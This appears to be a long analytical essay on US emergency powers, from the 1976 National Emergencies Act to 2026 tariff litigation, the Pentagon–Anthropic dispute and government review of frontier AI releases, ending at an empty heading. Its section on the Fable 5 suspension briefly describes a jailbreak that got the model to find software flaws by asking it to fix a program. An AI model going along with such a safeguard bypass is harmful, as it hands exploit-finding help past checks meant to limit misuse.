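In January 1973, as American troops were leaving Vietnam, the Senate set up a special committee on emergency powers, chaired jointly by Frank Church, a Democrat, and Charles Mathias, a Republican. Weitzman's *Back to Good* recounts that the committee found four national emergencies still in force: Franklin Roosevelt's over the banks in 1933, Harry Truman's over Korea in 1950, and Richard Nixon's over a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971. The committee also counted more than 470 significant statutes since 1933 that gave presidents emergency powers, such as seizing property, controlling transport and imposing martial law.

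Any emergency made all of these powers available, and a president did not have to show that the power he used was related to the danger. Officials used the Korean declaration to support the embargo on Cuba, to promote Air Force astronauts and to get passports for travelers who had lost theirs in Europe. Agencies had come to rely on the emergency for routine business, which helps explain why nobody had ended it.

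### The bargain of 1976

President Gerald Ford signed the National Emergencies Act on 14 September 1976. Two years later, it ended most of the powers that rested on the four old emergencies. For new emergencies, the president must publish each declaration, name the statutes he intends to use and report the costs to Congress. An emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Every six months, each chamber is supposed to consider whether to end it.

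The main safeguard was a legislative veto. Congress could end an emergency at any time by a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president.

The Senate committee's first draft would have ended an emergency after six months unless Congress voted to continue it. The executive branch objected, and the sponsors changed the draft so that emergencies would continue until someone ended them. Departments also persuaded Congress to exempt some statutes from the act. Church thought these concessions were unavoidable because he doubted that Congress could reclaim any of the powers without the president's cooperation.

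In return, Ford accepted the legislative veto, although his administration considered it unconstitutional. Antonin Scalia, the future Supreme Court justice, was one of the Justice Department lawyers who made that argument to Congress. Congress therefore gave up an automatic expiry date in exchange for a safeguard that a court might well strike down.

### How Congress lost its veto

*INS v. Chadha* (1983), the case that undid the bargain, was about deportation. Immigration law let the attorney general allow a deportable foreigner to stay, but either chamber of Congress could overrule the decision. The House did so in the case of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Chadha, holding that overruling the attorney general was a legislative act, so it had to pass both chambers and go to the president for signature or veto. Justice Byron White objected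 in dissent that Congress needed the legislative veto to keep some control over the powers it had delegated.

Under the National Emergencies Act, a resolution to end an emergency had to pass both chambers but did not go to the president. Many lawyers feared that a court might strike down the whole act for this reason. In 1985 Mathias proposed replacing the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which a president can veto. The Senate agreed by voice vote, with little discussion of the change, while debating a bill on the State Department's budget. If a president vetoes such a resolution, 34 senators can now keep the emergency in force by voting against an override.

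Weitzman argues that the Court's reasoning need not have covered a political decision like declaring an emergency, but concedes that the justices would probably disagree. Congress could have chosen a safer option in 1985 by going back to the committee's first draft, because a power that expires unless Congress passes a law to extend it raises no problem under *Chadha*. But that would have reopened the argument with the executive branch that the sponsors had lost in 1974.

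### The border emergency and after

For more than forty years Congress ignored its duty to review emergencies every six months. The first serious test came on 15 February 2019, when President Donald Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border. Congress had repeatedly refused to pay for the wall he wanted there, and the dispute had shut down much of the government. "I didn't need to do this," Trump told reporters, saying he wanted to build the wall faster. The declaration let the Defense Department move $3.6 billion from 127 military construction projects to the wall.

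Both chambers, including the Republican-controlled Senate, voted to end the emergency and did so again six months later. Trump vetoed both resolutions, and supporters in both chambers fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him. The first vote would have ended the emergency under the 1976 act as Ford signed it. Joe Biden ended the emergency on his first day in office in 2021, and Trump declared a new one on his first day back in 2025.

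Congress has ended one emergency under the act. In April 2023 Biden signed a joint resolution that ended the Covid-19 emergency about a month before he had planned to end it himself. In 2025 the Senate voted several times to end emergencies that Trump had used to impose tariffs. House leaders avoided a vote with a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count toward the act's deadline for holding one.

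### About fifty emergencies

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations, of which about 50 were still in force in June. The number in force is approximate because presidents neither renewed nor formally ended a few declarations, including one over swine flu in 2009.

The oldest emergency dates from 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but the emergency has now lasted 47 years. In November, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) extended it for another year, on the grounds that relations had not returned to normal and that the two countries were still carrying out the 1981 agreements.

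Most of these emergencies rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which replaced the peacetime part of the Trading with the Enemy Act. To use it, a president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mostly from abroad. The president may then freeze property in which foreigners have an interest and block or regulate dealings in it. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a Congressional Research Service report, counts 69 IEEPA emergencies up to January 2024 and notes that they often last nearly a decade.

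A defender of the system could fairly reply that these emergencies are mainly sanctions programs. Ending one might unfreeze the money of a hostile government or a drug cartel, which few members of Congress want. The number of emergencies therefore makes emergency rule in American life look more extensive than it is.

But presidents can use an old declaration for new purposes. In 2015 Barack Obama declared an emergency over foreign hackers. Biden's 2023 order on AI used that emergency to call for cloud computing companies to report foreigners who trained large models on their machines. Trump revoked the order but has kept renewing the emergency. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the president could probably respond under the existing declaration. IEEPA would not by itself allow an agency to run an American company's model, because it applies only to property in which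 a foreigner has an interest.

Other statutes have fewer conditions. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) reports that Trump used an "energy emergency", declared in January 2025, to invoke a waiver in the Defense Production Act. The waiver lifts limits on the president's power to direct investment in domestic industry and requires only that an emergency exist. Diamond also finds that, excluding IEEPA, Trump issued about as many emergency orders in one year as any other recent president did in four or eight. The use of the waiver is a matter of record, but the count is a crude tally of orders and proclamations that contain the word "emergency", and Diamond works for an environmental law group that opposes the energy policy.

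### The tariff ruling

In February 2025 Trump became the first president to use IEEPA to impose tariffs. The first tariffs were on goods from Canada, Mexico and China, in response to drug smuggling. In April he added tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from nearly every country, calling the trade deficit an emergency. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent for a time. Several small businesses and twelve states sued.

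On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the main opinion. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the government conceded that a president has no peacetime power of his own to impose tariffs, so it relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are sixteen words apart in the statute. Roberts pointed out that IEEPA never mentions tariffs or duties, and that the government could not name any other law in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. IEEPA also lets a president regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading would have made the act partly unconstitutional.

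The six justices in the majority disagreed about whether to apply the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress to exercise an extraordinary power. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the doctrine, and they rejected the government's request for an exception for emergency statutes. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

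Brett Kavanaugh, joined in dissent by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued that a power to ban imports should include the milder power to tax them. It seems odd that a president could stop all French wine at the border but not put a 1 percent tariff on it. The majority replied that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it takes money from American importers for the Treasury. Kavanaugh also cited Nixon's 1971 import surcharge, which a specialist appeals court had upheld under the Trading with the Enemy Act. The majority did not think one limited ruling could settle what Congress meant in 1977.

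Gorsuch added that once courts read a doubtful statute as giving the president a power, the veto can make that power "almost impossible for Congress to retrieve". Posner and Vermeule thought the ratchet theory lacked such a mechanism.

Trump ended the tariffs the same day but proclaimed a new import surcharge under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which caps such surcharges at 15 percent. Textiles and Trade (2026) notes that the surcharge can last only 150 days unless Congress extends it. The government had collected more than $200 billion under the old tariffs, and the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Media Roundup* points out that the Court gave no guidance on refunds.

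The Supreme Court restored the limit on tariffs about a year after Trump first broke it. As in the steel seizure case of 1952, private companies had clear losses and could sue. But the Court did not decide whether the emergencies were genuine, and they remained in effect. In March Trump renewed the trade deficit emergency, which still allows him to use IEEPA's other powers.

### What the states did

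Governors closed businesses, schools and churches in the spring of 2020, mostly under emergency laws written for floods and storms. Many of these laws let a governor renew a state of emergency indefinitely. Legislators of both parties began to object as the orders stretched into months.

Kaiser Health News, a nonprofit newsroom, found that at least 26 states had passed laws permanently weakening public health powers by September 2021. In early 2023, The Washington Post counted at least 30, nearly all with Republican legislatures. Both counts include laws against mask or vaccine requirements as well as limits on governors, so fewer states changed who controls an emergency. Party does not fully explain these laws, because some legislatures limited governors of their own party. Ohio's Republican legislature overrode a Republican governor's veto to give itself the power to cancel health orders,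 and New York's Democratic legislature withdrew special powers it had given to Governor Andrew Cuomo.

Pennsylvania repeated the history of the National Emergencies Act in about fifteen months. State law appeared to let the legislature end an emergency by resolution, and the legislature passed one in June 2020. Governor Tom Wolf, a Democrat, did not comply. On 1 July the state's supreme court held that the resolution had to go to the governor, as *Chadha* would have required for a similar resolution of Congress. Wolf vetoed it, and the Republican majority lacked the two-thirds needed to override him.

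Pennsylvania legislators then proposed amending the state constitution. An amendment must pass the legislature in two successive sessions and win a popular vote, and the governor cannot veto it. Voters narrowly approved two amendments on 18 May 2021. An emergency declaration now expires after 21 days unless both chambers extend it, and they can end it sooner by simple majority without the governor's consent.

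The legislature ended the Covid-19 emergency on 10 June. This changed little in daily life, because Wolf had already lifted most restrictions and lawmakers kept many of the emergency waivers of regulations until the end of September. The new rule had more effect on an older emergency over opioid overdoses, which Wolf had renewed every 90 days since January 2018. It ended in August 2021 when legislative leaders declined to extend it.

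Wolf's administration also looked for authority in an older disease control law, which the acting health secretary used at the end of August to order masks in schools. The state supreme court struck down the order in December.

In early 2021 Kentucky's legislature limited the governor's emergency powers by statute, without needing to amend the constitution. One bill made a governor's emergency restrictions on schools, businesses, worship and gatherings expire after 30 days unless legislators extended them. A companion bill let businesses and schools stay open if they followed federal health guidance. Governor Andy Beshear, a Democrat, vetoed both, and the Republican majority overrode him on 2 February. An override in Kentucky takes only a majority of the members of each chamber, so a veto usually only delays a bill.

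A judge blocked the laws until August, when Kentucky's supreme court ordered that they take effect. Delta patients were then filling the state's hospitals, and Beshear had to call a special session to keep his emergency measures. Legislators extended the emergency until January 2022 but ended the statewide mask requirement in schools and let local boards decide. They later extended the emergency again, then ended it in March 2022 over his veto.

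Kentucky's legislature sits for only part of the year, and only the governor can call it back. That once favored the governor, who could act alone for months. Under the 30-day rule, he now has to call legislators back if he wants to extend an emergency order while they are out of session.

### Did some states go too far?

Public health officials objected that some of the new laws would lead to more deaths in the next epidemic. Three weeks is a short time for a legislature to act, but an outbreak that doubles every three days grows 128-fold in that time. Lawmakers also wrote rules with COVID-19 in mind that applied to all diseases. North Dakota, for example, barred state officials from requiring masks. The National Association of County and City Health Officials warned in 2021 that the ban would apply even in an outbreak of tuberculosis.

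The objection is strong against laws that take away a tool altogether. It is weaker against Pennsylvania's amendments, because a governor there can still act on the first day and has three weeks to persuade the legislature. A hostile majority might refuse an extension for political reasons, as Wolf's supporters feared, but it would have to do so publicly during the emergency. Kentucky's legislators kept part of the emergency in force when they had the choice.

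These state limits count as restored, and some are now stricter than before the pandemic. The ratchet thesis predicts the opposite. But no state has faced another pandemic under the new rules, so we don't yet know whether the limits will last.

### Who could end an emergency

The main difference between Washington and these two states was what happened when a legislature and an executive disagreed.

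| Government | How the legislature can end an emergency | Can the executive block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, 1976 to 1985 | Simple majority in both chambers | No |
| Congress since 1985 | Simple majority in both chambers, or two-thirds after a veto | Yes, with a little over a third of one chamber |
| Pennsylvania in 2020 | Simple majority in both chambers, or two-thirds after a veto | Yes, with a little over a third of one chamber |
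| Pennsylvania since May 2021 | By doing nothing for 21 days, or sooner by simple majority | No |
| Kentucky since 2021 | By not extending the main restrictions after 30 days, or by passing a law | It can delay a law, but a majority of all members can override |

Politics also mattered, since in Pennsylvania and Kentucky one party controlled the legislature and the other held the governor's office. So did public attention, since closed schools and restaurants affected nearly everyone, while most Americans never notice a sanctions program. But the border emergency was just as well known, and majorities in both chambers of Congress voted twice to end it, without effect. Pennsylvania's legislature failed to end the governor's emergency in 2020 but succeeded a year later, with the same governor and the same party in control, because the rule had changed.

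Congress could copy Pennsylvania's default without amending the Constitution. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a bipartisan bill, would end most new emergencies after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue them, much as the Senate committee proposed in 1974. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* lists it among several reform bills in the 2023–2024 Congress, none of which became law. Diamond expects Trump to veto any such bill, so its supporters would need the two-thirds majorities they could not reach in 2019.

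## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

Most limits in the earlier cases came from constitutions, statutes or official rules, but in 2026 the Pentagon fought over limits that a company had written into its contract terms. Anthropic let the military use its Claude models for almost anything except mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both exceptions. When the company refused, the Pentagon excluded Claude from military systems as a security risk. One federal court ruled against the government in August, and another ruled for it in September.

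### The terms before the dispute

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use it to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The government had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for secret work, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The ban on the two uses was in force throughout, and nobody at the Pentagon had described it as a security problem.

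Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the ban. It could not shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. It also could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk score that Claude Gov recorded for each one, so it might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken the terms.

### The demand and the refusal

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks. Amodei thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. His objection to mass surveillance was also partly technical,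 since Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers security, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

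The government probably could not have removed the restrictions by issuing priority orders under the Defense Production Act. The regulations let a supplier refuse such an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government might have replied that a supplier cannot use its terms to defeat the purpose of the act. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the act, so no court had to decide the question.

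Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The government later conceded that no statute allowed the order to contractors.

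Michael wrote the formal justification afterwards, in a four-page memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said that they were "very close here".

Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Michael had better evidence from a December meeting. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at that meeting to call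 them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two bans. A commander would have good reason to dislike that arrangement, although it covered only the two excluded uses.

### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. The contract language it published allowed use for all lawful purposes but barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a clause, also tied to existing law, against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified systems.

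OpenAI's clause on weapons is much weaker than Anthropic's because its limit depends on the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can change. OpenAI replied to such criticism by saying that it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety systems and involve employees with security clearances. In a memorandum to his staff, Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater", though he was criticizing a direct competitor on the day it had taken his customer. A company that runs its own servers may also learn more about how the Pentagon uses its model than Anthropic could.

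### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. It challenged one designation before Rita Lin, a trial judge in San Francisco. It challenged the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., because challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 go directly there.

| | Section 3252 of the defense code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
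|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Did the Pentagon punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, afterwards |
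| Result | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The appeals court upheld it on 25 September, 2 to 1 |

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same actions without the speech.

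Lin found that Anthropic had met the test. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic became more hostile in the press. The Pentagon had tolerated the two exceptions for about two years, but punished Anthropic the day after Amodei's public refusal. Lin also found that Anthropic was not an adversary likely to sabotage anything. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act counted against him, since it implied that Claude was essential to national security. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to buy AI from another company.

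In Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but held that the Pentagon had excluded Claude because the company refused an essential contract term. They said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. They also excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic had received the Pentagon's reasons on 19 March and answered them, and Hegseth had then refused to change his mind.

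The appeals court's account of the motive plausibly explains why the government decided to stop using Claude, because buyers often go elsewhere when they cannot get a term they consider essential. It does not explain why the government tried to stop every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic. It also fits poorly with the government's statement to Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this to mean that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing.

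### Influence over a model as a security risk

The September ruling matters most for AI firewalls because of how Katsas and Rao interpreted the 2018 act. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), they took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Anthropic controls how Claude behaves by training it, and it declines to allow two uses. In the majority's view, this met the act's definition. The judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief on Anthropic's side, calls the ruling a troubling precedent.

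By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. An installed model is a fixed file that Anthropic cannot access, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The majority answered that Anthropic still shapes every new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This answer is partly convincing, because testers can try only a small fraction of the requests a model will receive, and a military that keeps an old model for years will fall behind.

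But every developer has the same influence over its models. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Anthropic differed in refusing the Pentagon's terms. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", limited its meaning to subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

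A developer could train its next model to refuse to assemble files on Americans from location data an agency has bought. This would enforce a ban on mass surveillance far better than a contract clause, because it would work even where the developer cannot see the prompts. But under the majority's interpretation, the developer would be manipulating the model to deny a function, so making its limit more effective would also give the government a better argument for excluding the company. If the developer relied on the contract alone, it would be back in Anthropic's position in 2025, unable to tell whether the customer was complying. Even then, its ability to retrain the next version could count as a risk.

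The ruling lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier that insists on such limits, but it does not make the limits illegal, and another secretary could choose to accept them. It also does not give the government a right to use a model that its developer withholds. The ruling weakens company-enforced limits by making them more expensive to keep. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, although her March injunction blocked many of them and the company kept growing.

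The ruling may not stand, because Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Anthropic complained that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, since it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November. The California case may also continue. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal. In early September, after Lin's ruling, Michael insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms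 Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

### Who should decide

The government's main argument is that voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off money, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. If each supplier adds its own conditions, the military's options in a war could depend on the opinions of several executives. Thayer (2026), a lawyer who filed a brief for the government's side, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier selling the military an essential tool while keeping control over its lawful uses.

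The Pentagon also said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic had excluded. A spokesman said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, the exceptions would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and the dispute was mostly about who had the right to set them.

Anthropic replied that a promise to obey the law means little where the law doesn't address an issue or is out of date. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Pentagon directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. It does not require a person to approve each attack. The laws of war also apply, including the duty to distinguish soldiers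 from civilians, but no federal statute bans autonomous weapons. The secretary of defense can rewrite the directive and need only notify Congress within 30 days.

The law on surveillance is stricter but has a large gap. The Fourth Amendment and FISA restrict wiretaps and searches, yet no statute defines or bans "mass surveillance" as such. Agencies can still buy data from commercial brokers. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress it had bought phone location data that included Americans. Human analysts could never study millions of such records closely, which used to protect most people. A capable model could combine those records with other data to describe where each person sleeps, works and worships. The White House's June memorandum does not close this gap, since it adds nothing to existing bans.

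In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require human authorization before an autonomous weapon kills and would bar the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The bill has not become law.

The government is right that a company is poorly suited to make national policy on weapons. But its argument is strongest where Congress has decided something, and Congress has left most of the decision on these two uses to the department that wants the models. A statutory ban would also remove the problem that the appeals court created. The banned use would no longer be lawful, so a company could refuse it without asking for more than the Pentagon's own contract language allows.

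### Pressure without an emergency

No crisis caused the Pentagon's demand. By Anthropic's account, the Pentagon first made it in September 2025, months before the Venezuelan raid. The war with Iran started on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump and Hegseth announced their measures. Hegseth also let the Pentagon keep using Claude for up to six months, which he would have been unlikely to do if he thought Claude was an immediate danger. Lin found no urgency that could justify acting without notice.

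The dispute began in ordinary politics, but the war made judges more willing to defer to the government. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed one company's financial losses against interfering with military supplies "during an active military conflict". In September the majority also accepted that the Pentagon had needed to move quickly.

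For the ratchet thesis, the two exceptions count as untested because no emergency power overrode them and Anthropic never gave them up. The Pentagon got around them by turning to suppliers that would accept its terms, which even Lin said it was free to do. But by April, according to news reports in the court record, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic's leverage comes mainly from the fact that some agencies still want its products.

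Few companies can count on that. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defense research institute RUSI, argues that without a shared standard each laboratory has to negotiate with the government alone, and that a newly designated company has little leverage to refuse further requests. The Army put similar pressure on ITT in 1945, but it needed all three telegraph companies because each carried different messages, so one company's refusal would have denied it part of the traffic. AI models are much easier to substitute for one another, so one developer's refusal protects the public only if its competitors also refuse.

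## Government control over the release of frontier models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in software very quickly, and withheld it from the public as too dangerous. Anthropic's models had become hard for the government to ignore, and by early May the White House was writing guidance that would let agencies use the newest ones, even though the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk two months earlier. Alarm about such models soon affected the whole industry. In June the government blocked two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to delay another, and by August it had a secret procedure for examining new models before release.

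### From deregulation to testing

President Trump had begun his term by rescinding Joe Biden's order on AI, and Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris a few weeks later that the future would be won "by building". Mythos made that position harder to defend, because a model that finds software flaws can help its users either fix them or exploit them. Anthropic gave only a small group of organizations access to Mythos, through Project Glasswing. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, so Anthropic's restrictions alone could not contain the danger. White House officials began to consider a formal review of all new models. Some wanted the government to see each model first but have no power to block it.

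On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had let the government test their models since 2024. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This makes sense for testing, since evaluators learn little about whether a model can plan an attack if it refuses to try. But it also gives officials the version most useful for an attack. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

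Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that went further. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the NSA uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a draft in May had asked for at least 90 days before public release. Officials and developers choose together which partners get early access. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory license.

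One critic told PBS that giving the NSA director so much discretion was a "dangerous precedent" because the government could use that discretion against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government acted against Anthropic, but under a different law.

### The blocking of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards that made it fit for general use. It also released Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

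The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence to the contrary. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release, but this cooperation did not protect Anthropic from a sudden ban.

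The Commerce Department relied on export law, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as sending it to that person's country. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that this covers the use of a model over the internet. Users receive the model's answers but not its weights, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that these rules do not cover. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. But the rules let foreigners in the United States receive software in the form a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable code from it. Also, one rule the department cited concerned military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, while the letter covered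 foreigners from all countries.

When Trump signed his order, Just Security predicted that courts would immediately stop any permit system without a plausible basis in statute. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added new safeguards, and Fable came back the next day. The quick end to the dispute probably left a judge with little reason to rule on whether the ban had been legal.

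In return, Anthropic committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, according to Lutnick's letter, which Axios quoted in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick did not elaborate, so it is unclear how much freedom the company gave up.

### Is participation voluntary?

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day as Lutnick's letter, but only to a few partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had asked it to limit the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had given its approval.

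The government denies that it approves releases. In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need the government's explicit approval for the partners in Project Glasswing and in Daybreak, OpenAI's similar program. A White House official replied that participation was "voluntary" and that the government did not "provide approvals for AI releases". The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* compares that statement with the blocking of Anthropic's models and accepts the account given by CNBC's sources.

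CNBC's sources said the approvals would go through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software flaws. Trump's order had called for such a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing repairs. A separate clause, about developers who volunteered, let officials help choose early users. If the sources were right, then within about seven weeks of the order, a body meant to get software repaired was taking control of who could use the models, which would be a quick case of function creep. However, the sources are anonymous, and the White House disputes their account.

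The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the ban on Anthropic's models implicitly threatened every other developer. The center is a liberal think tank, but conservatives have made the same complaint. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, also called the system de facto licensing.

The White House's description is accurate under the published rules, since no statute or public order requires a developer to submit a model. OpenAI could have refused, but two weeks earlier its main competitor had lost its best products overnight because of a letter that gave no details. OpenAI may also have shared the government's worries or wanted its goodwill, so the delay does not prove that it gave in to a threat. The ban on Anthropic is clearer evidence of government control, because Anthropic had no choice.

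### What the August framework requires

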